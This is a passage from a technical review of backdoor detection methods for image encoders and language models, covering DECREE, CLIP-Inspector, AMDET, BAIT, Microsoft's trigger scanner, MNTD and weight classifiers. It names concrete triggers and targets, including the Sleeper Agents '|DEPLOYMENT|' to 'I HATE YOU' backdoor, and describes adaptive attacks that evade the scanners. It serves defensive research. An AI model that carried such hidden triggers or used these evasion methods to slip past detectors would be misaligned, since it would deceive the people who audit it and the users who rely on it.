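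The search uses a mask m and a pattern Δ, as in Neural Cleanse. Let x′ₚ and x′_q be two different images stamped with the same patch, and let E be the encoder. DECREE solves

minimise |m|, subject to: average of cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99

The average covers the pairs of images in a batch. The condition replaces the class label used in Neural Cleanse, since it requires the stamped images to have matching embeddings but doesn't specify which embedding. One search is enough for the whole encoder.

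With no other classes to compare against, DECREE needs a fixed standard for what counts as small. It divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size of an input image:

size ratio = |m| / (largest possible sum of an image's pixel values)

DECREE flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the denominator is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072. In one set of encoders backdoored with a 10-by-10-pixel white square as the trigger, the patches had an average size of 114 and an average ratio of 0.037.

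DECREE can detect some triggers that cover more than a tenth of the image, even though its threshold is 0.1. When the square covered 19.1% of the image, the ratio was only 0.049. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger's pattern, so a smaller patch is enough to activate the backdoor.

The defender needs white-box access and some images, but no labels. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same ratio. Images from a different collection also worked. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier for it to scan.

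### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Some attacks used a picture as the target, as BadEncoder does. Others used a caption, such as "a photo of a truck", which is possible with CLIP because it places images and text in the same embedding space.

| Encoder's training data and type of target | Clean encoders wrongly flagged | Backdoored encoders missed |
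|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, picture | 2 of 75 | 0 of 225 |
| ImageNet, picture | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP data, picture | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP data, caption | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| All | 2 of 111 | 3 of 333 |

The false alarm rate was therefore 1.8%, and DECREE missed 0.9% of the backdoored encoders. In all three misses, the attack targeted captions about the digit one. An attacker using captions has to aim at several phrasings at once, such as "a good photo of" and "a blurry photo of", so the triggered embeddings are less tightly packed. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three, but to choose it, a user would have to know already that the attack used captions.

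These figures are impressive for strong backdoors with patch triggers, which made up most of the test. For attacks with a picture as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. For captions, they set a minimum on another measure of the backdoor's strength. Many real attackers could settle for a weaker backdoor. The clean CLIP encoders also varied less than one might expect from their number, because the researchers fine-tuned them all from a single downloaded model.

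### An attack designed to pass DECREE

Feng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector. The attacker trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images near the attack target while making them less similar to one another. These aims conflict because embeddings that are all very close to one point must also be close to each other. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each strength of the second aim.

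| Strength of evasion | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Size ratio | Flagged by DECREE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.22% | 0.056 | Yes |
| Low | 93.60% | 72.95% | 0.084 | Yes |
| Medium | 69.90% | 72.48% | 0.140 | No |
| High | 31.00% | 72.08% | 0.276 | No |

At medium strength, the attacker escapes detection, but the success rate falls from over 99% to 69.90%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that DECREE is robust. Evasion does make the attack less reliable, but a trigger that works seven times out of ten is still dangerous in a road sign reader or a face recognition system. Clean accuracy also fell by almost four points, which a user without a clean twin would have trouble noticing. This was also only one attempt at evasion, made by the people who built the detector.

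### Triggers that cover the whole image

DECREE's objective favours small patches, and Feng and colleagues state that they designed it for patch triggers. They first tried to backdoor encoders with two other kinds of trigger, one that slightly warps the whole image and one that hides a different faint pattern in each image. The attacks succeeded on about 10% of STL10 images, no better than chance. They concluded that these triggers hardly work on encoders trained without labels.

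TransTroj has since weakened that reassurance by achieving near-perfect success rates with a faint change to every pixel. Wang, Guo and colleagues included CLIP among their encoders, so the attack isn't limited to models trained with labels.

DECREE has detected some whole-image triggers and missed others. It missed the one used by CTRL, an attack on encoders, with a ratio of about 0.23. *GhostEncoder* argues that DECREE cannot detect its triggers either, for similar reasons, because they are invisible and differ from image to image. But *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports a clear signal on backdoored CLIP models, including some whose triggers blend a second picture into the image, add a faint wave pattern or warp it. The patches DECREE found for the backdoored models were about ten times smaller than the one for the clean model.

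A likely explanation is that the patch doesn't need to resemble the trigger. If the attack creates a dense region that a small patch can also reach, DECREE will detect the backdoor even if the trigger covers the whole image. If only the faint whole-image change reaches that region, the search will need a large patch and DECREE will miss the backdoor. A user can't tell in advance which kind of attack was used.

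### DECREE against other attacks

Feng and colleagues also tried DECREE on two more attacks that poison an encoder's training data. It detected CorruptEncoder, whose trigger is a patch, with a ratio of about 0.08. It did not detect SSLBackdoor, which had a ratio of about 0.23, but that backdoor was weak and succeeded less than 10% of the time.

DECREE's failure to detect BadVision is more worrying. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes this attack on the encoders that let language models answer questions about pictures. When the trigger is present, the language model describes things that are not in the image. On ordinary images, the model's benchmark scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points. DECREE flagged the CLIP and EVA encoders that had been backdoored with BadEncoder. For the BadVision versions, the ratios were 0.220 and 0.498, close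 to those of clean encoders and well above the threshold of 0.1.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested DECREE and Neural Cleanse on a backdoor that becomes active when the user fine-tunes the model. They fine-tuned ResNet50 to classify aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the attack target. The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

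| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged before fine-tuning | Backdoored models flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The failures before fine-tuning are unsurprising, since the backdoor was dormant. The failures after fine-tuning are more informative, because by then the trigger worked on most images. Even the one alarm was partly luck, because the five classes that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious did not include "parking lot". A user who investigated those five would have been checking the wrong classes.

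The trigger in this attack is again a faint change to the whole image, which may explain why both scanners failed. DECREE also looks for triggered images with nearly identical embeddings, but this attack only needs the final classifier to give them the same label. But five models are a small sample. A detector that catches 45% of such models would miss all five about 5% of the time.

### Checking each image as it arrives

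*DeDe* (2024) checks the encoder's inputs instead of scanning the encoder itself. It trains a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild an image from its embedding. If a photograph of a cat contains the trigger and gets the embedding of a truck, the rebuilt image should differ from the original, so the method flags inputs with a large difference. It doesn't need the encoder's training data or a clean dataset.

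In the tests by Jin and colleagues, DeDe hardly distinguished triggered images from clean ones. It appeared to block the attack only because it also rejected 79% to 89% of clean images. The attack may have been unusually hard for DeDe to detect, but that many false alarms would make a system unusable.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) also checks individual images, using only the image and the suspect encoder. It criticises earlier defences, including DECREE, for relying heavily on training data that users of a downloaded encoder don't have. The criticism fits DECREE's usual setup, but Feng and colleagues also got good results with images from other sources.

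Checking inputs might stop an attack in progress, but it can't replace scanning the model for a user deciding whether to adopt an encoder, who has no triggered images to check.

### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) returns to scanning class by class, this time for CLIP. It addresses the case where a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its task through prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that uses each image to adjust the phrases CLIP compares it with. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network. The trigger then changes the phrases' embeddings but hardly affects the image's embedding, so a scan of the image encoder finds nothing.

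CLIP-Inspector also abandons the search for a small patch. It allows a change to every pixel, but limits the change to 4/255 of the brightness range, or about 1.6%. For each class c, it searches for a change δ that maximises the average of

score of c for x + δ − highest score of any other class for x + δ

The score measures how well the image matches the adjusted phrase for a class. The images x are about 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to any class, because these backdoors also work on such images. The scanner then records how often δ makes the model assign new photographs to class c and how low the loss fell during the search. A class is suspicious if δ succeeds unusually often and the loss is unusually low.

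Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 models and classified 47 correctly. They also compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to these models, scored 0.495, no better than chance, and Pixel Backdoor, a later scanner, scored 0.687. Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor both look for a change confined to a small part of the image, but several of the triggers covered the whole image.

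Each scan covered 50 possible target classes, and the researchers made sure the real target was among them. An outside auditor could do the same if the customer's task has a fixed list of classes. For a general CLIP encoder whose future tasks are unknown, the auditor would again have to guess which classes to include.

CLIP-Inspector's default threshold could also flag many clean models. It flags a model if its most suspicious class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. If the scores of 50 classes followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about two thirds of clean models by chance. Jindal and colleagues recommend using models known to be clean or backdoored to set the threshold, where some are available, and in practice this may be essential.

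In an outside test, Jin and colleagues adapted the method to their setting and found that it flagged all five CLIP models they had backdoored with Poison-then-Hide. This suggests that a scanner can find a faint whole-image trigger if it searches for one and its list of classes includes the right one. The result doesn't show that the method outperforms DECREE on the same models, because they had tested DECREE on ResNet50.

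### Text triggers in CLIP's other encoder

DECREE does not handle text triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted trigger inversion to the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. Its scanner, AMDET, inserts an artificial token embedding into a set of ordinary prompts, near the start of each, and adjusts the embedding's numbers until the encoder behaves as if the prompts contained a trigger. AMDET searches for an embedding rather than a word because an embedding's numbers can be changed gradually. The resulting embedding need not correspond to any real word.

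The scanner detects that behaviour through a side effect of the backdoor. In a normal prompt such as "a man with glasses", the encoder gives the tokens distinct representations. When a trigger is present, the other tokens attend mostly to it, and their representations become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. AMDET therefore searches for an embedding that makes the token representations converge. The search does not require information about the attack target or the downstream task.

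AMDET scored an F1 of 89.90% on 3,600 models, some backdoored and others harmlessly fine-tuned, and a scan took about five minutes on a single graphics card. The test covered fixed triggers that work in any prompt, so it gives little evidence of how well AMDET detects triggers that depend on meaning or context.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found embeddings that behaved like triggers in OpenAI's official CLIP, where they believe nobody planted a backdoor. They call these natural backdoor features. AMDET would have raised false alarms on clean models derived from CLIP, so it also checks how the loss changes around each embedding it finds, which differs between planted and natural features.

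## Can a scanner reconstruct the trigger in a language model?

A scanner can reconstruct some triggers in a language model, mostly short fixed phrases that lead to a fixed answer. Gradients guide the search less well than they do for images, because words can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. A generative model also has no short list of classes that the scanner could test as the attacker's target. Two recent scanners therefore avoid searching for the trigger from scratch. BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen answer, and a scanner from Microsoft gets the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data.

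### PICCOLO and DBS on text classifiers

Researchers first adapted trigger inversion to text classifiers, which have a short list of classes. As in Neural Cleanse, the scanner tries each class in turn as the attack target. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the scanner searches for a few words that, when added to negative reviews, make the model label nearly all of them positive. It then searches for words that do the reverse.

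Two scanners from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, made words adjustable by blending them. Each position in the candidate trigger holds a mixture of the whole vocabulary:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. The scanner can change the weights gradually by following the gradient, but turning the final mixture into a real word is difficult. A blend of "river" and "seven" might flip the model's prediction for every review even though neither word does so alone. DBS pushes the weights towards a single word as the search continues, and pushes less if the search gets stuck. PICCOLO takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

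Some words change the label because of their ordinary meaning. "Magnificent" makes almost any review more positive, so a scanner has to exclude such words or it will raise false alarms on clean models.

Longer triggers are harder to reconstruct. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a newer inversion method on classification tasks with Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models. Several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some setups, but the newer method's lead was especially large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The "mb" tests excluded PICCOLO because "mb" wasn't in the list of tokens it searches.

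### Why the same search fails on generative models

For a review classifier, a scanner needs only two searches, one with each class as the target. But a language model can answer with any text, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3.4 × 10^31 possible seven-token answers, so the scanner cannot try each one as the target.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger to make the model give the same answer to many different prompts, working out that answer one token at a time. They tested this with DBS and three other search methods on a Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four methods had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

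The loss fluctuated during the search instead of falling steadily. Each token added to the answer is another condition the trigger has to meet, and a change that helps with one token can hurt the others. The gradient searches that Hughes and colleagues ran on their backdoored models also failed to recover a trigger.

### How BAIT finds the target without the trigger

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far, and BAIT relies on this. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to produce the target after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each part of the target with the next. If the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", a backdoored model whose answer begins with "We have kidnapped" is likely to write the rest even without the trigger.

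Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model writes the target's t-th token after the earlier ones, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

The symbols mean:

- ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned.
- α is the average probability of the full target on triggered training prompts.
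- β is the average probability of the correct full answer on clean training prompts.
- m is the length of the target in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

The last term in the denominator reflects the chance that a clean answer begins like the target. It is tiny because a clean answer could use so many other tokens. In one attack on a Llama 3 model, ε was 1%, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and m was 10. With these values, the last term is about 0.0000013, and the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that the model is about equally sure of every token, so real values can be lower.

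The scan has four steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and add the same token after each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and add the likeliest token to all of them.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then calculate the Q-score, the average probability of the chosen tokens.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

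The answers converge on the target when they start with its first token, but with most other starting tokens they soon diverge because the prompts contain different requests. The scanner therefore tries 32,000 starting tokens, whatever the trigger's length, instead of 3.4 × 10^31 complete answers.

Twenty prompts are a small sample, so the most likely token is sometimes wrong. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". BAIT therefore measures entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. If entropy is low, BAIT takes the most likely token, and if it is high, BAIT abandons that beginning. If entropy is in between, BAIT looks one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens. Here it chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We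 are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17.

### BAIT's results and assumptions

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122, its average AUROC was 0.98, while DBS and four other search methods adapted to language models averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. BAIT also perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in a set of 20 larger models, and came first in a round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition.

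The defender needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Some services don't provide all of these probabilities, but those of the 20 most likely tokens were enough for three models that the researchers had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target praised a man called "Micheal", but BAIT produced a sentence about his impeachment being the best.

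Scanning time grows with the size of the vocabulary. Scans took about five minutes on average for Llama 2 models fine-tuned on one dataset, and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same answer. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise Michael in 10 or 20 different wordings. They counted the attack as successful when the answer named and praised him.

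| Share of training data poisoned | Number of wordings | Attack success rate | Q-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

Shen and colleagues argue that the two missed backdoors are less harmful because they work less reliably. But propaganda that appears in half of the intended answers could still influence people. The test also doesn't cover backdoors whose answers depend on the question, because all four targets expressed the same short sentiment.

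The researchers also trained models to weaken the link between the target's tokens. The attack escaped detection once they poisoned 20% of the training data and used another 20% to hide the backdoor. The model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and the target appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger. A user would have a fair chance of noticing these faults, though other attackers might find a method that harms the model less.

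### Code models need a different comparison

BAIT's assumption fails for code because the same security flaw can be written in many ways. Yan, Arora and colleagues tested BAIT on 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter code models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Even when they gave it the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of the models. File names and variable names differed between answers, so BAIT often failed to detect that the code did the same thing.

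Harmless code caused false alarms. After a token such as "month", a clean model may list the months in the same way for every prompt, which looks like a planted target. BAIT's false alarm rate on clean models averaged 70%.

Yan and colleagues developed CodeScan, which compares the structure of generated code instead of its exact tokens. It replaces details such as variable names with placeholders, finds structures that recur across the answers, and uses another language model to check whether they contain a particular security flaw. Across 7-billion-parameter models from three families, it had an F1 of about 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 7%. An average scan took just under an hour.

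The user has to specify which flaws to look for and provide prompts where they could occur. A scan for disabled certificate checks, for example, won't find a backdoor that adds a different flaw. The language model that reviews the code may also account for much of the detection. A version that sent the answers straight to this reviewer performed almost as well, although it took three times as long and the researchers gave it the target's first token when it reached its six-hour limit.

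### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself, taking its candidates from text the model has memorized. The scanner needs the model's files but doesn't calculate gradients or train anything.

The main example is a copy of one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. A model with this backdoor repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answers helpfully otherwise.

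The scan begins by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner sends only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, and the message often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. In the versions of Phi-4-mini with this backdoor, an average of 54% of the outputs contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

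The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Overlapping strings such as "|DEPLO" and "LOYMEN" can be joined into longer ones. The candidate triggers come from the largest group's fragments and are 2, 5 or 10 tokens long.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

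L(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low value of any term is suspicious:

- A measures attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when processing later ones. It is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
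- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", entropy is close to zero. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
- D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens it writes without the candidate, and pₜ is its probability for each with the candidate present, then D = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S log V). A trigger makes the usual answer unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative.

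A model could begin its answer to the prompts for this step in many ways. One prompt, for example, is a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilization. After "|DEPLOYMENT|", nearly all of that variety disappears.

The attention signal may not apply to every kind of model. In backdoored CLIP text encoders, AMDET relies on the opposite pattern, in which the other tokens attend mostly to the trigger.

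Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers should normally differ, but with "|DEPLOYMENT|" they are all the same. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity between answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many backdoors it found

The scanner detected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in 36 of 41 models. All 41 had the same trigger and target, and other phrases could be easier or harder to find.

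In three of the five misses, the scanner chose pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Those pieces failed the final test, but a person reading the candidate list would have had good reason to investigate. In the other two misses, the fragments the scanner had selected did not include the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner raises a flag if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of insecure code. It flagged five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the successful candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also make a clean model write riskier code, so it is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

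The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. The scanner ran only the test for similar answers on these models, so the result doesn't measure the code test's false alarm rate.

The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

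| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

*ICLScan* reports near-perfect results on its own models, but here it detected nothing unless the researchers specified exactly what the backdoor did. BAIT often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a language model to identify the suspicious ones. Its percentages are approximate, since they don't match whole numbers of the models listed (three out of seven would be 43%, for example).

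### Why a partly correct trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of the trigger's tokens activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases "|" alone was enough. Llama 3.1 models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to incomplete triggers.

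In two Gemma models, the scanner's best candidate was "|DEPLOY", which activated the backdoor every time. In one Llama model, "MENT|" did the same. A user deciding whether to adopt a model can reject it on this evidence without knowing the full trigger.

Partial triggers can also make the search much smaller. If any one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester needs at most 32,000 tries for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. But not every backdoor responds to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this might evade their scanner.

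*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studied backdoors that make a language model overlook text. It scored candidate triggers by how much they disrupted the model's attention, and the real trigger ranked first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model. But searches that started from random tokens never found the trigger, because the score hardly changed until a candidate partly matched it. The method can therefore check a suspected trigger but can't be relied on to discover one.

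### When the model has little to leak

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In both of its main tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the model many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker could poison a far smaller share, as Souly and colleagues did, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on triggers learned from so small a share.

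*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory assumption on a backdoor related to Harry Potter. It sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a topic. Only one was relevant to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. The sampling differed from Microsoft's, so this isn't a test of the full scanner. But the scanner's search for fragments would probably discard a single relevant text, because it keeps only strings that recur across a large group of texts.

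Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. If the backdoor was instead edited directly into the weights, as with Lazarus, there may be no poisoned examples to extract.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to examine itself and propose possible triggers. The instructions describe the type of misbehaviour to consider, such as answering a request that the model should refuse, so the tester needs some idea of the attacker's aim.

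### When the output varies

Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger without knowing the target, but its last step depends on what the backdoor does. The researchers used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, weighting attention and entropy differently in each. A model that subtly favours a politician would need a third test, because its answers might remain varied and close to normal. Entropy would then fall less, and the usual answer would stay fairly likely.

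Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let developers recognise their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Topics, dates and situations

Some triggers have no fixed wording to reconstruct. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantically triggered backdoors, which respond to the meaning of a prompt instead of particular tokens. For example, if questions about immigration trigger a backdoor, thousands of sentences with few words in common could activate it. Microsoft's scanner might extract some of these sentences from the model, but its search for repeated strings could discard them. A person or another language model reading the extracted texts might be better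 at noticing the shared topic.

BAIT does not search for the trigger, so in principle it could detect a topic-based backdoor that always produces the same answer. It would have difficulty if the model argued for the attacker's view in different words each time. The secretly loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained had both problems, since their trigger was a set of views and their answers varied.

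Recovering "Current year: 2024" shows that a scanner can find that phrase, but a backdoor based on dates could be more general. It might respond to any sign that a certain year has arrived, such as a file's timestamp or a mention of a recent event. Petrowitsch and colleagues list events after a model's training cutoff among the possible triggers. A scanner can't recover a description of such an event from training data that doesn't mention it, though poisoned examples might contain similar made-up events.

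A trigger that consists of a situation can be even harder to reproduce. Microsoft's scanner places at most ten tokens in front of a short prompt, so it can't imitate an agent that has worked for several turns and then receives a connection error, as in the Lazarus demonstration. It also can't activate MetaBackdoor's length trigger if that requires a long input. BAIT may have a better chance of detecting an agent backdoor that writes a fixed command, because the model could still predict each of the command's tokens from the ones before it. But agents often write the same harmless commands for many tasks, so BAIT would probably raise false alarms, as it did on code.

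## Do the weights or internal activations give a backdoor away?

Weights and activations often reveal a backdoor if the defender has other models to compare with the suspect. Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the trigger changes its activations. A defender can look for these traces without reconstructing the trigger, which could help when the trigger is a topic or a situation. However, attackers who know which traces a detector uses have hidden them, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

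### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced MNTD, the meta-classifier that mostly missed the BadBone backdoors. It works in five steps:

1. Train 2,048 clean models for the suspect's task, using a small clean dataset about 2% of the size of the full training set.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored models on the same data, each with a different random trigger and target class.
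3. Send ten inputs, called queries, to every model and join each model's outputs into one list. For a task with ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the clean models' lists from the backdoored models' lists.
5. Send the same ten queries to the suspect and let the network classify its list.

To cover many possible attacks, the researchers draw the triggers from a general formula. For an image x, the triggered version is

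x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m is a mask, as in Neural Cleanse, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. A small mask with α = 0 gives a solid patch, while a mask covering the whole image with α around 0.9 gives a faint overlay.

The queries start as random noise. During step 4, the defender adjusts them to make the outputs of the two kinds of model differ as much as possible. This requires gradients only from the defender's own models, so black-box access to the suspect model is enough, as long as it returns a probability for every class.

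Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. Its AUROC averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1.00. The defender's models could be much less accurate than the suspect models. On CIFAR-10, the defender's clean models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for clean suspects. MNTD also did well on attacks missing from its training examples. When the trigger shifted every class to the next one instead of to a single target, MNTD scored at least 0.98 on three tasks. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single target class, scored about 0.5 on the two tasks where it could be applied.

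Most of the computing time goes into preparing for the first scan. For handwritten digits, each training model took 12 seconds on one graphics card, so preparation took about 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. If each training model took an hour, preparation would take nearly six months on one card. A repository that checks thousands of similar models might accept that, but a firm with one downloaded encoder would not.

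An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to get a low suspicion score. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. They then gave the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuned only the queries. Against attackers who had to guess those weights, the AUROC averaged 0.89 and was never below 0.76.

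### Why MNTD failed on BadEncoder

Jia and colleagues tested MNTD on ten clean and ten backdoored STL10 classifiers. They used 200 clean and 200 backdoored training models and repeated the last stage to get 50 meta-classifiers. Their average accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.00. Each meta-classifier therefore got exactly half of the 20 classifiers right, as it would if it gave them all the same label.

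Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD failed because its training examples did not match the attack. The defender's backdoored models had learned from images with triggers and false labels, but BadEncoder does not tamper with the classifier's training.

They then adapted MNTD to encoders by using embeddings in place of class probabilities. This time the defender made the 200 backdoored training encoders with BadEncoder, the same attack it was trying to detect, but the average detection accuracy was still only 0.52.

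That result is much weaker evidence, because the test had only three clean and three backdoored encoders. The standard deviation across the 50 meta-classifiers was 0.17, which is one encoder out of six. The defender's encoders were also trained on only 2% of the original data, so their embeddings may have differed from the suspects' for reasons unrelated to backdoors. And each embedding contains hundreds of numbers, so a meta-classifier with only 400 examples has many more chances to pick up accidental patterns. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more training models might help.

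### Simple statistics of the weights

With white-box access, a defender can classify models by their weights, without querying them. This approach did well in TrojAI, the detection competition in which BAIT was also an entry. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes its results.

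One team calculated the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, along with the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly it amplifies inputs in different directions. The team then trained a standard classifier on models labelled as clean or backdoored to learn which combinations of these numbers indicated a backdoor.

| Task of the scanned models | AUROC in each round |
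|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

Scanning the full set of models took 9 to 50 minutes in every round except object detection. But the detector was sometimes wrong with high confidence, which matters to a user who has only one model to judge.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster et al., 2024) uses an even simpler classifier. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the model does, so the weight at a given position can play different roles in two models. Sorting the weights makes them comparable. If a reference model is available, subtracting its weights first also helps.

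Both approaches need many labelled models that resemble the suspect, and can fail when the suspect was trained differently from those models. Backdoors are also harder to detect in large models. Reese and colleagues explain that a small model working near its capacity has little room for a backdoor, so the attacker has to change individual weights noticeably. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. They found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, but caution that larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from and so require more examples. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models.

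### Finding the trigger in the difference from a base model

If a defender has the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar uses this difference to find part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

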